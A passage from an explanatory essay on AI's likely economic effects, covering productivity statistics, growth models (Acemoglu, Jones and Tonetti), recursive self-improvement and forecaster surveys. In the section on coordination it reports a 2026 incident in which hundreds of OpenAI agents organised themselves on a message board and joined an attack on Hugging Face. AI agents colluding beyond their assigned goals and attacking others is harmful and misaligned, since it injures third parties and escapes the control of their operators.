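The delay with computers was shorter, but long enough to puzzle economists. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% between 1995 and 2004 before falling back, so computers produced only about a decade of faster growth even though they changed most offices.

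Baily and colleagues suggest why some technologies raise growth for longer than others. A one-off innovation raises growth only while it spreads. If a new tool raises output by 5% and takes ten years to reach every firm, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth over that decade and nothing afterwards. A general-purpose technology keeps improving and leads to further inventions, so new gains begin before the old ones run out. An invention that makes research cheaper can also have a lasting effect.

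They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI belongs in both of the longer-lasting categories, and conclude that its adoption will speed up productivity growth. Computing power, for example, keeps improving. A $349 graphics processor delivered 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price per unit of computing power fell by a factor of nearly 60. But they describe AI's effect on productivity so far as uncertain, and cheaper computing does not guarantee that firms will find valuable uses for it.

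The historical comparison also has a selection problem. It covers steam, electricity and computers, which are famous because they succeeded, but leaves out the many technologies that also had no visible effect on national productivity in their first few years and never became important.

AI should have a shorter delay than electricity had, because a firm can start using a new model the day it comes out, without replacing its buildings. Four years of modest productivity growth is only weak evidence against a coming transformation, but ten more years of it would be much harder to attribute to a delay like electricity's in the 1890s.

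### When the J-curve would be wrong

With the J-curve, proponents of transformative AI can reconcile almost any productivity figure with their view. They can attribute weak productivity to firms still investing and strong productivity to the returns on that investment. Neither outcome supports their view unless they say beforehand when the returns should start and how large they should be.

Slow productivity growth is only weak evidence against transformative AI because, judging by earlier technologies, it is almost as likely if transformation is coming as if it is not. A rise in growth from 1.5% to 2.2% is similarly weak evidence in favour, since an ordinary useful technology or a recovery from the pandemic could also produce it.

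Evidence that firms had spent little on training and reorganisation would count against the J-curve as an account of AI, because there would then be no large investment missing from the statistics. It would also count against the J-curve if firms that had reorganised around AI were no more productive five years later than similar firms that had not. At the national level, the account would fail if most firms used AI heavily by the mid-2030s and total factor productivity was still growing no faster than before, with no new and equally large wave of reorganisation under way.

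Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, an economist sceptical about the effects of recent technology, that American nonfarm productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the beginning of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so he should win if it averages about 1% for the remaining three years. But a win would be weak evidence of transformation, because 1.8% is below the post-war average and the 2020 jump in productivity counts towards the decade's average.

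### How long a gain takes to show

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to see a small effect in national data. Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of *σ* percentage points, and AI permanently raises the average by *δ*. The standard error of an average over *n* years is *σ* ÷ √*n*. Requiring the rise to be at least two standard errors gives:

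years needed = (2*σ* ÷ *δ*)²

If annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a rise of half a point takes 36 years to detect and a rise of one point takes nine. Official growth figures for 2021 to 2025 are 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.76 points. Excluding 2022 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.46 points.

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Years needed, 2021–25 noise | Years needed, leaving out 2022 |
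|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 50 | 3 |
| 1 point | 12 | less than 1 |
| 3 points | 1.4 | less than 1 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | less than 1 |

Five years is a very short period for estimating noise, especially when it includes a pandemic. The true figure for ordinary times probably lies between these two figures. The calculation also assumes that economists know exactly what average growth would have been without AI, and that noise is independent from year to year. If they instead had to estimate the earlier average from an equal number of years, the time needed would double.

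Productivity growth averaged 2.4% in 2023–25, 0.9 points above its rate in the previous business cycle. By the same calculation, this rise is less than one standard error with the higher noise figure and could easily be chance. With the lower figure, it is more than three standard errors, and chance is a poor explanation. Economists would then still have to separate AI's effect from those of the recovery after 2022, weak hiring and extra equipment.

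Some estimates of AI's effect on productivity are too small to detect in national statistics. Detecting the gain that executives reported, about 0.1 percentage points a year, would take more than a thousand years at the higher noise figure. Daron Acemoglu's forecast for the next decade is of a similar size.

Large effects would be easier to detect. If total factor productivity growth rose from 1% to 4% a year, and labour productivity growth rose by the same three points, the change would stand out within about a year and a half, even with the higher noise figure. American productivity growth of 2.1% over the latest year is therefore strong evidence that no such acceleration has yet begun, but weak evidence about whether one will begin in the 2030s.

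## What growth models say about the step from ability to growth

National statistics only cover past growth, so economists use growth models to estimate what AI might do in the 2030s. These models are sets of equations that turn assumptions about AI's abilities into a growth rate. Their results differ enormously. One well-known forecast is that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while in one simulation income becomes infinite around 2060. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the economy's work AI will take over and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

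### A forecast by multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's forecast for the next decade, whose formula Merali borrowed, multiplies four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

A task counts as exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other estimates into the same formula.

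| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each at most about three times Acemoglu's, but together they make the result nearly ten times larger. With the lowest and highest inputs they found in the literature, the gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also compared AI with electricity, which raised European productivity growth by about 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and with computers, which raised American growth by about 0.8 points around 2000.

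Acemoglu thinks even 0.7% is too high. The early experiments mostly covered tasks that AI can learn easily because success is easy to measure, and he expects smaller savings on the rest. He therefore predicts a gain of less than 0.55% over ten years in his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He kept to that figure in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

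Newer evidence challenges the share of tasks worth automating more than any other input. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision and assumes costs never fall. Aghion and Bunel's 50% assumes they fall by 22% a year, and the computer vision study gives about 80% if they halve every year. The price of a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, much faster than either of those rates. Even if the cost of useful work has fallen more slowly, and computer vision is a poor guide to language models, 23% now looks too low.

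Exposure has probably risen too, since agents can now finish many freelance projects that early chatbots could hardly attempt. Of the inputs, the cost saving has the weakest evidence of an increase, because experiments with workers had mixed results and software releases rose only slightly.

If we raise only the share worth automating to 80%, Acemoglu's formula gives 2.4% over ten years. If we also raise exposure to 60%, it gives 7.4%, or about 0.7 points a year. Other recent estimates are similar. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 American industries and gets up to 0.9 points a year. An earlier study involving Filippucci added the speed of adoption to the formula. According to SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, it projected annual labour productivity growth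 of 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan.

This formula cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs. Even if AI could do every task, every task were worth automating, and AI cut labour costs to zero, the gain would be 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research, as Aghion and Bunel note about their own estimate.

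Acemoglu's forecast is weak evidence about what very capable AI would do, because he assumes that AI will not become very capable within the decade. He told Fortune that huge productivity gains would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that it is near. He disagrees with the enthusiasts mostly about the technology, so the test results and freelance trials are directly relevant.

### Why free work adds so little

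The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which is accurate for small changes in cost. When some tasks become extremely cheap, the effect on output depends on how well those tasks can replace others. For example, a restaurant that is short of cooks gains little from unlimited free accounting.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make such weak links the centre of their model. The reasoning resembles the ten-part job, where one bad part ruined nine good ones, but here it limits how much an economy produces. Suppose AI makes one group of tasks free and leaves the others as they were. A general form of the formula used earlier for code and human review combines the two groups:

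Y^ρ = a·F^ρ + b·H^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

*Y* is total output, *F* is the output of the tasks that will become free, *H* is the output of the other tasks, and *a* and *b* are their weights. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between *F* and *H*, and *ρ* is negative when *σ* is below 1.

In a competitive economy, the first group's share of total costs is *s* = *a*(*F* ÷ *Y*)^ρ, so the other group's share is 1 − *s* = *b*(*H* ÷ *Y*)^ρ. Once the first group costs nothing, firms can use as much of it as they like. *F* grows without limit, and because *ρ* is negative, *F*^ρ shrinks to zero. If *H* stays the same, the new output *Y′* satisfies:

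Y′^ρ = b·H^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ

Taking both sides to the power 1 ÷ *ρ* gives the growth in output:

Y′ ÷ Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 38 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 512 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and by 20% if it were 0.9. Jones and Tonetti use one third of GDP as a rough figure for all cognitive labour. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an infinite supply of cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth.

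These gains are so small partly because the calculation holds the output of the other tasks fixed. Many of the people AI replaced would move to tasks that people still did. Suppose people did all the work in an economy, AI took over a third of it, and everyone it replaced was just as good at the rest. The remaining tasks would have 1.5 times as many workers, so at an elasticity of 0.3 output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. But an accountant would take years to retrain as a nurse and might never be very good at it, so the true figure probably lies in between.

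### The evidence for weak links

The choice of elasticity matters far more than any of Acemoglu's inputs. Jones and Tonetti support their choice with estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating new tasks, which makes labour and capital easier to substitute for each other.

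Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that this share rose. It did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though computers have become much more powerful. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, although a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to then.

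This is good evidence about past computers, which carried out instructions while people decided what to calculate, but weaker evidence about AI that could make those decisions itself. A long rise in computing's share of income would be a sign that AI is different. The rise would have to continue after data centre construction slowed, because the construction boom could cause a temporary rise, as the boom of the 1990s may have done.

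### Two simulations of the coming decades

The free-task calculation describes a single jump in output. To get a growth rate, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over more tasks each year. A firm gains almost nothing when it first automates a task, because it switches just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do.

By one estimate, the productivity of machines at their tasks in American business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster since 1950 than the productivity of people at theirs. Capital receives 35% of income, so this accounts for about 1.3 points of growth a year (0.35 × 3.6), roughly all the growth in total factor productivity. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

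Those estimates depend on how quickly firms automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti had a language model judge. The model listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one by a given year. Its estimates put the automated share of business tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms actually automated at half that rate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical result is therefore much less certain than the 87% figure suggests.

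In the two simulations of future growth, better machines produce more output, which pays for more research, which in turn improves the machines. One simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI like past automation | AI like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
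| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Outcome around 2060 | Income 13% above its old trend | Infinite income |

Infinite income is impossible, so predicting it means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Even the fast version takes about 40 years to reach infinite income, because people still do some essential tasks for most of that time. If people always had to do a few of those tasks, income in the model would never become infinite.

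In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti also compare a future where machines eventually do every task with one where 3% of tasks always need people. Growth eventually explodes in the first and becomes very slow in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the model is right, we could not tell from decades of growth figures which future we are in.

The fast version is easier to check because it starts in 2020, with growth of 4.2% a year. American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since then, so the economy has not followed that path. It could still do so later, which would delay the explosion.

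The slow version is closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number *Φ*, which measures how strongly better technology feeds back into further improvement through machines, output and research. When *Φ* is below 1 and people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth eventually settles at:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

In the slow version, *Φ* is about 0.95. With population growth of 1%, long-run growth is then 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to approach that rate. If *Φ* were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%. If *Φ* is above 1, as in the fast version, growth explodes. An error of a few per cent in the inputs would therefore change the long-run result completely but hardly affect the next few decades.

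Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and its figures have changed. In February 2026 they estimated the machines' lead at 5 points and attributed about half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk on the paper. In the March version, these figures were 3.6 points and 87%. The slow acceleration remained after the revisions and is the more robust finding.

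### How growth could explode

An economy that builds more machines today eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could build workers as well as machines, and this limit would disappear. Growth would then depend on how much output the economy reinvested:

growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machines − rate at which machines wear out

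In Jones and Tonetti's model, a typical modern economy reinvests 20% of its output, produces about $0.40 of output a year from each dollar of capital, and loses 5% of its capital a year to wear. With these values, the equation gives growth of 3% a year. The table shows what happens if AI does all the work and better technology raises the output from each dollar of capital.

| Output per dollar of machines | Growth a year |
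|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% |
| $0.80 | 11% |
| $1.60 | 27% |
| $3.20 | 59% |

Two doublings of machine productivity bring growth almost to Davidson's threshold of 30%, and a third takes it far past that. AI would also do the research that raises machine productivity, so the doublings could come faster as the economy grew. A higher rate of reinvestment also raises growth. At a rate of 50%, growth would be 15% before any improvement in technology.

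Jones and Tonetti cite several works that take this possibility seriously, including ones by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), Epoch AI (2025), and Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025). These arguments emphasise different conditions:

- Erdil and Besiroglu's argument needs AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Without that, labour stays scarce and the ordinary limits on growth return.
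- Epoch's GATE model also needs investment in computing power to keep automating more tasks, and to produce enough output to pay for the next round.
- Davidson and co-authors' argument needs enough total feedback between research, technology and output, which may be possible even if no single kind of research could sustain an acceleration alone.

All three also depend on physical inputs keeping up. AI can't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out in a summary of Jones's work. As human labor stopped limiting growth, shortages of electricity, minerals or permission to build would limit it instead.

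History gives some reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and Jones argues that none of these changed the long-run rate. But all of them left people doing a large share of essential work, so they don't show what would happen if that share approached zero. The case that growth would then become explosive is strong, but growth theory can't tell us whether AI will get that far, because that depends on its capabilities and on robotics.

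### Whether AI research can feed itself

AI developers may be the first to see such feedback, because their product helps with their own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say the important question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

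They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The time needed to match GPT-2's performance on its training objective fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Greater efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It can make the next improvement harder to find, because researchers have already used the easy ideas, but it also produces more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if:

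effect of efficiency on further progress + (effect of capability on progress × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up progress by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows down unless developers keep adding people or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and a 1% gain in capability speeds up progress by 1.4% instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself.

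Full automation of AI research would therefore not guarantee acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Acceleration could also begin while people still did part of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition for a sustained acceleration holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, which would be too low. They think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a sustained acceleration in the near future.

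The figure of 9% per point may be too high. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year, so gains of 9% per point would multiply research productivity by 3.6 in a year. The figure also comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

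Anthropic's reported 1.9-fold acceleration is a partial check, though its interval is too wide to establish even a doubling. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace out of a total increase of 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

That is a substantial effect, but it is a one-time increase in pace. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, and Anthropic's data come from a period when the industry's computing power was growing fast. Past improvements in algorithms have also depended on growing computing power, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If AI proposed ten times as many experiments but the company could run only twice as many, the shortage of chips would limit progress.

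Even a real acceleration might have little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ability that most work requires. AI could become much better at AI research but remain poor at dealing with clients or repairing boilers. So a doubling of Anthropic's pace is better evidence that test scores will keep rising than that economic growth will increase.

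### Objections to the slow forecasts

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but in practice solving a bottleneck is very profitable, so inventors should concentrate on it. For example, if cheap AI software left a shortage of electricians, a robot that could rewire a house would be extremely valuable.

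This would speed up the removal of weak links, but the incentive is not new. Care for the elderly has been expensive for decades, and people still do most of it. Jones and Tonetti took their rate of automation from a record that includes past attempts to automate such work. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made inventors better at solving the remaining problems, as well as more eager to try.

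Coey thinks AI might raise the returns to research above their historical level by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it treats all ideas as one kind. These seem the stronger objections, given how close the slow version's *Φ* is to 1. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version partly answers them, since it includes much faster progress and still takes about 40 years.

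He also suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour. This may change less than it seems to, because the model already allows machines to replace people completely in a task, and a digital worker is a machine that has become good enough to do so. The effect would depend on how quickly digital workers could take over the tasks that people still do, and how cheaply firms could copy them. Coey accepts that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. He was responding to an early draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040.

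Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but expects automation much sooner. He predicts general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The elasticity between tasks would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. He thinks Jones and Tonetti miss the change because their data end between 2017 and 2023.

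Jones and Tonetti's equations imply, as McCluskey argues, that growth explodes once machines do everything. He expects this sooner than they do, but his evidence is mostly METR's time horizons and other tests of cognitive work, which he assumes will generalise to physical work. METR did find a similar trend in self-driving, but from weaker data. Time horizons for software are little help in predicting when a robot will be able to calm a patient with dementia or run a kindergarten, two of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. If robots improve as McCluskey predicts, the slow forecasts will look wrong by the early 2030s.

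### Competent workers who can't work together

Benchmarks mostly test one AI system at a time, but groups do most of the work in firms. In the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use this difference to explain how AI could improve so much on tests with so little economic effect. Their model separates competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

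In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. The model combines a firm's average skills with a harmonic mean, which penalises weakness in either one:

competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coding + 1 ÷ writing)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both has an average skill of 5 in each, so its competence is 5. An AI system with a skill of 3 in both would easily beat each of these people on an individual test, but a firm of its copies would be less competent than the human firm. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so they can't compensate for each other as different people can. An AI system's test score could therefore rise from 1.8 to almost 5 while AI firms remained less competent than human ones. AI firms might still find customers, because copies are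 cheap to make and skilled people are scarce.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. For a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *c*, the example uses:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals, which keeps growing as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1 workers.

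| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, with competence of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | about 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling competence doubles output per worker but leaves the best firm size unchanged. Raising coordination from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the best firm size five times larger. When coordination is above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive, and if the market is large enough, one giant AI firm takes it over.

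Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In one version of the example, Imas and colleagues hold the AI's skills at 4 and gradually raise its coordination from 0.80. Near 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. When they instead raise the AI's skills from 3 to 3.4 in a firm that employs both people and AI, the number of coders and writers falls smoothly.

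The change in output is less dramatic than the change in who produces it. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 only about doubles output per worker, the same gain as doubling competence. Crossing the threshold at 1 also has a small immediate effect. By the formula, a firm of a million AI copies produces only about 32% more per copy with coordination of 1.02 than with coordination of exactly 1. The model is therefore a better argument that AI could suddenly reorganise industries than that it could suddenly cause explosive growth.

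Imas and colleagues cite evidence that today's AI systems coordinate badly. In one set of tests, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because of lost information, conflicting goals and poor checking. In another, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. They also cite an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They present this as a breakdown, which it was for OpenAI, but hundreds of agents also organised themselves without instructions. This suggests that keeping AI agents to their assigned goal may be harder than getting them to cooperate.

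The paper describes the formula in its example as somewhat ad hoc and cautions that the results are not forecasts. Nobody has yet measured where an AI system falls on the paper's scale of coordination, so the growth model can explain the small economic effects of AI so far but did not predict them. Researchers could test it by giving the same large project to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI model and measuring the output per copy. If output per copy began to rise with the number of copies, that would be a warning of rapid change that single-agent benchmarks would miss.

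## What researchers, forecasters and financial markets conclude

Growth models leave open how capable AI will become and how quickly firms will use it, so researchers who accept the same test scores and productivity figures still disagree about what to expect. They disagree mostly about why the economic effects have been small so far, and four explanations have prominent defenders.

### Capability comes first

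Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treat rising capability as the best available sign of economic change. They assume that growth depends on the supply of skilled people, above all researchers. AI that could do researchers' work would make that supply almost unlimited, because developers can copy the AI. If AI is approaching that level, a transformation is likely and will show up late in productivity figures.

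In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He did not expect instant results, because experiments take time and institutions move slowly.

The main objection is that research has weak links of its own. Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Wang, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this objection in a 2023 essay on why transformative AI is hard to achieve. They imagined a research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids. If AI does only the summarising, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who thinks that automating most but not all of invention would bring no acceleration at all.

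Defenders reply that AI will automate AI research first, and that the resulting systems will work out how to automate everything else. Ramani and Wang call this a narrow path, because many of the same hurdles apply to automating AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has started to speed up AI research. There is no comparable evidence yet that the resulting systems will remove the obstacles in laboratories, factories and hospitals.

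### Spread through the economy sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did, even if test scores keep rising rapidly. They argue that the pace depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI and reorganise around it. Habits, laws and the need to prove that a system is safe constrain both steps, in their view, and a better model does little to speed them up. In a later guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean small or predictable.

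Ramani and Wang give examples of such barriers. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median wage, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s, despite early hopes that it would make electricity almost free.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that electricity is the wrong comparison for a machine that can do an employee's job, since firms hire people all the time without rebuilding anything. He argues that a digital worker should be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the firm could copy its best digital workers.

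One explanation for slow adoption is that an employer can hold a person responsible for mistakes, while nobody has a reliable way to certify an AI system for the same role. This is convincing for hospitals and banks, but less so for advertising or small software projects, where a firm can throw bad work away, so slow adoption there needs another explanation.

### An ability is missing

Patel argued in December 2025 that AI models must lack something workers have, because their economic effects are small. Firms would rush to buy anything that could replace office workers and professionals, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but AI developers earn only a small fraction of that.

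His main candidate is learning on the job. A new employee becomes useful over months by learning the firm's preferences and remembering past mistakes, but a language model starts each task much as it started the last one. In June 2025 he guessed that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by about 2032.

METR's contractors, who didn't know its software, were slow to make repairs, which suggests that learning a client's ways is very valuable. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast, which seems to suggest the opposite, but the index's projects come with complete briefs, and such learning matters least in that kind of work.

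Patel's argument is weak where it infers from low revenue that AI lacks an essential ability. Competition can push prices far below the value of the work, and checking AI's output can take nearly as much effort as doing the job. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, even though the motors of the 1890s lacked no essential ability. Patel's comparison to hiring shows only that a complete substitute for a worker would spread quickly. A model that could do four fifths of the job might spread slowly even if it learned well.

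### Productivity as the only sound test

Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by its observed effects because they doubt that anyone can list in advance the tasks an economy needs. A system might do every task on the list and still fail at one nobody thought to include. Productivity growth measures useful work almost by definition. They conclude that we should judge AI by productivity and start from the historical record, in which trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year.

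The effects of a transformation appear late in productivity, as both the Industrial Revolution and Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation suggest. Productivity is therefore a good test of whether a transformation has happened but a poor basis for forecasting one. Ramani and Wang could fairly reply that a late result is better than a wrong one, and they do recommend tracking innovation in many fields rather than only in AI.

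Each position would be in trouble if certain things happened:

| Position | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Capability comes first | For five years, AI can do a month of most office work for less than a person would charge, firms use it freely, and growth stays near 2% |
| Spread sets the pace | Several long-established industries double their output per hour within three years of a model's release |
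| An ability is missing | AI developers' revenue approaches total office wages although models don't learn on the job, or models do learn on the job and firms still hardly use them |
| Productivity is the only sound test | Measures of capability correctly predict, years ahead, which industries' productivity will jump |

Start-ups could help show whether slow adoption or a missing ability is limiting the economic effect of language models. They have no old workflows to redesign, so if old habits are the main obstacle, start-ups with a handful of staff should already be taking large markets from established companies. They should run into the same limits as everyone else if the models lack something essential. New apps have multiplied in the app stores while total app use has not risen, which is slight evidence for a missing ability, although weak demand for more apps would produce the same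 pattern.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of expectations is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those invited.

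Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in American GDP.

| Group | 2045–49, overall forecast | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
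|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast is near 30%, even if machines outperform people at most things. If progress is rapid, economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. That is about 2.6 times the recent rate of 0.97%, slightly less than the threefold rise that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors require for AI to count as transformative. Economists are very uncertain, and their typical 80% range for growth with rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%.

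In their written explanations, economists mostly gave reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), they cited the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, along with ageing populations, trade wars and the time needed to build power plants. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs, as Karnofsky and Amodei do.

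Karger and colleagues' survey also suggests that economists disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the dispute over growth came from different expectations of how capable AI will become.

A rough calculation shows how disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress can change growth forecasts more than disagreement about its likelihood. Suppose growth is 2.5% without rapid progress and 3.5% with it. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Going from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth only from 2.57% to 2.70%. Now suppose two economists both give it a 14% chance, but one thinks it would bring growth of 2% and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 3.3%.

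This result may overstate how much of the disagreement is about economics. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, but growth in the late 2040s also depends on how AI capabilities change after 2030. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 but different AI in 2045 would seem to disagree about the economy, though they may only disagree about AI.

The scenarios have also become dated quickly. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Within months of the survey, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. The two measures are not equivalent, because the scenario requires human levels of cost and reliability and METR's tasks are less messy than client work. Still, the economists who gave the slow scenario a 39% chance would probably give it a lower one today.

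### How earlier forecasts have fared

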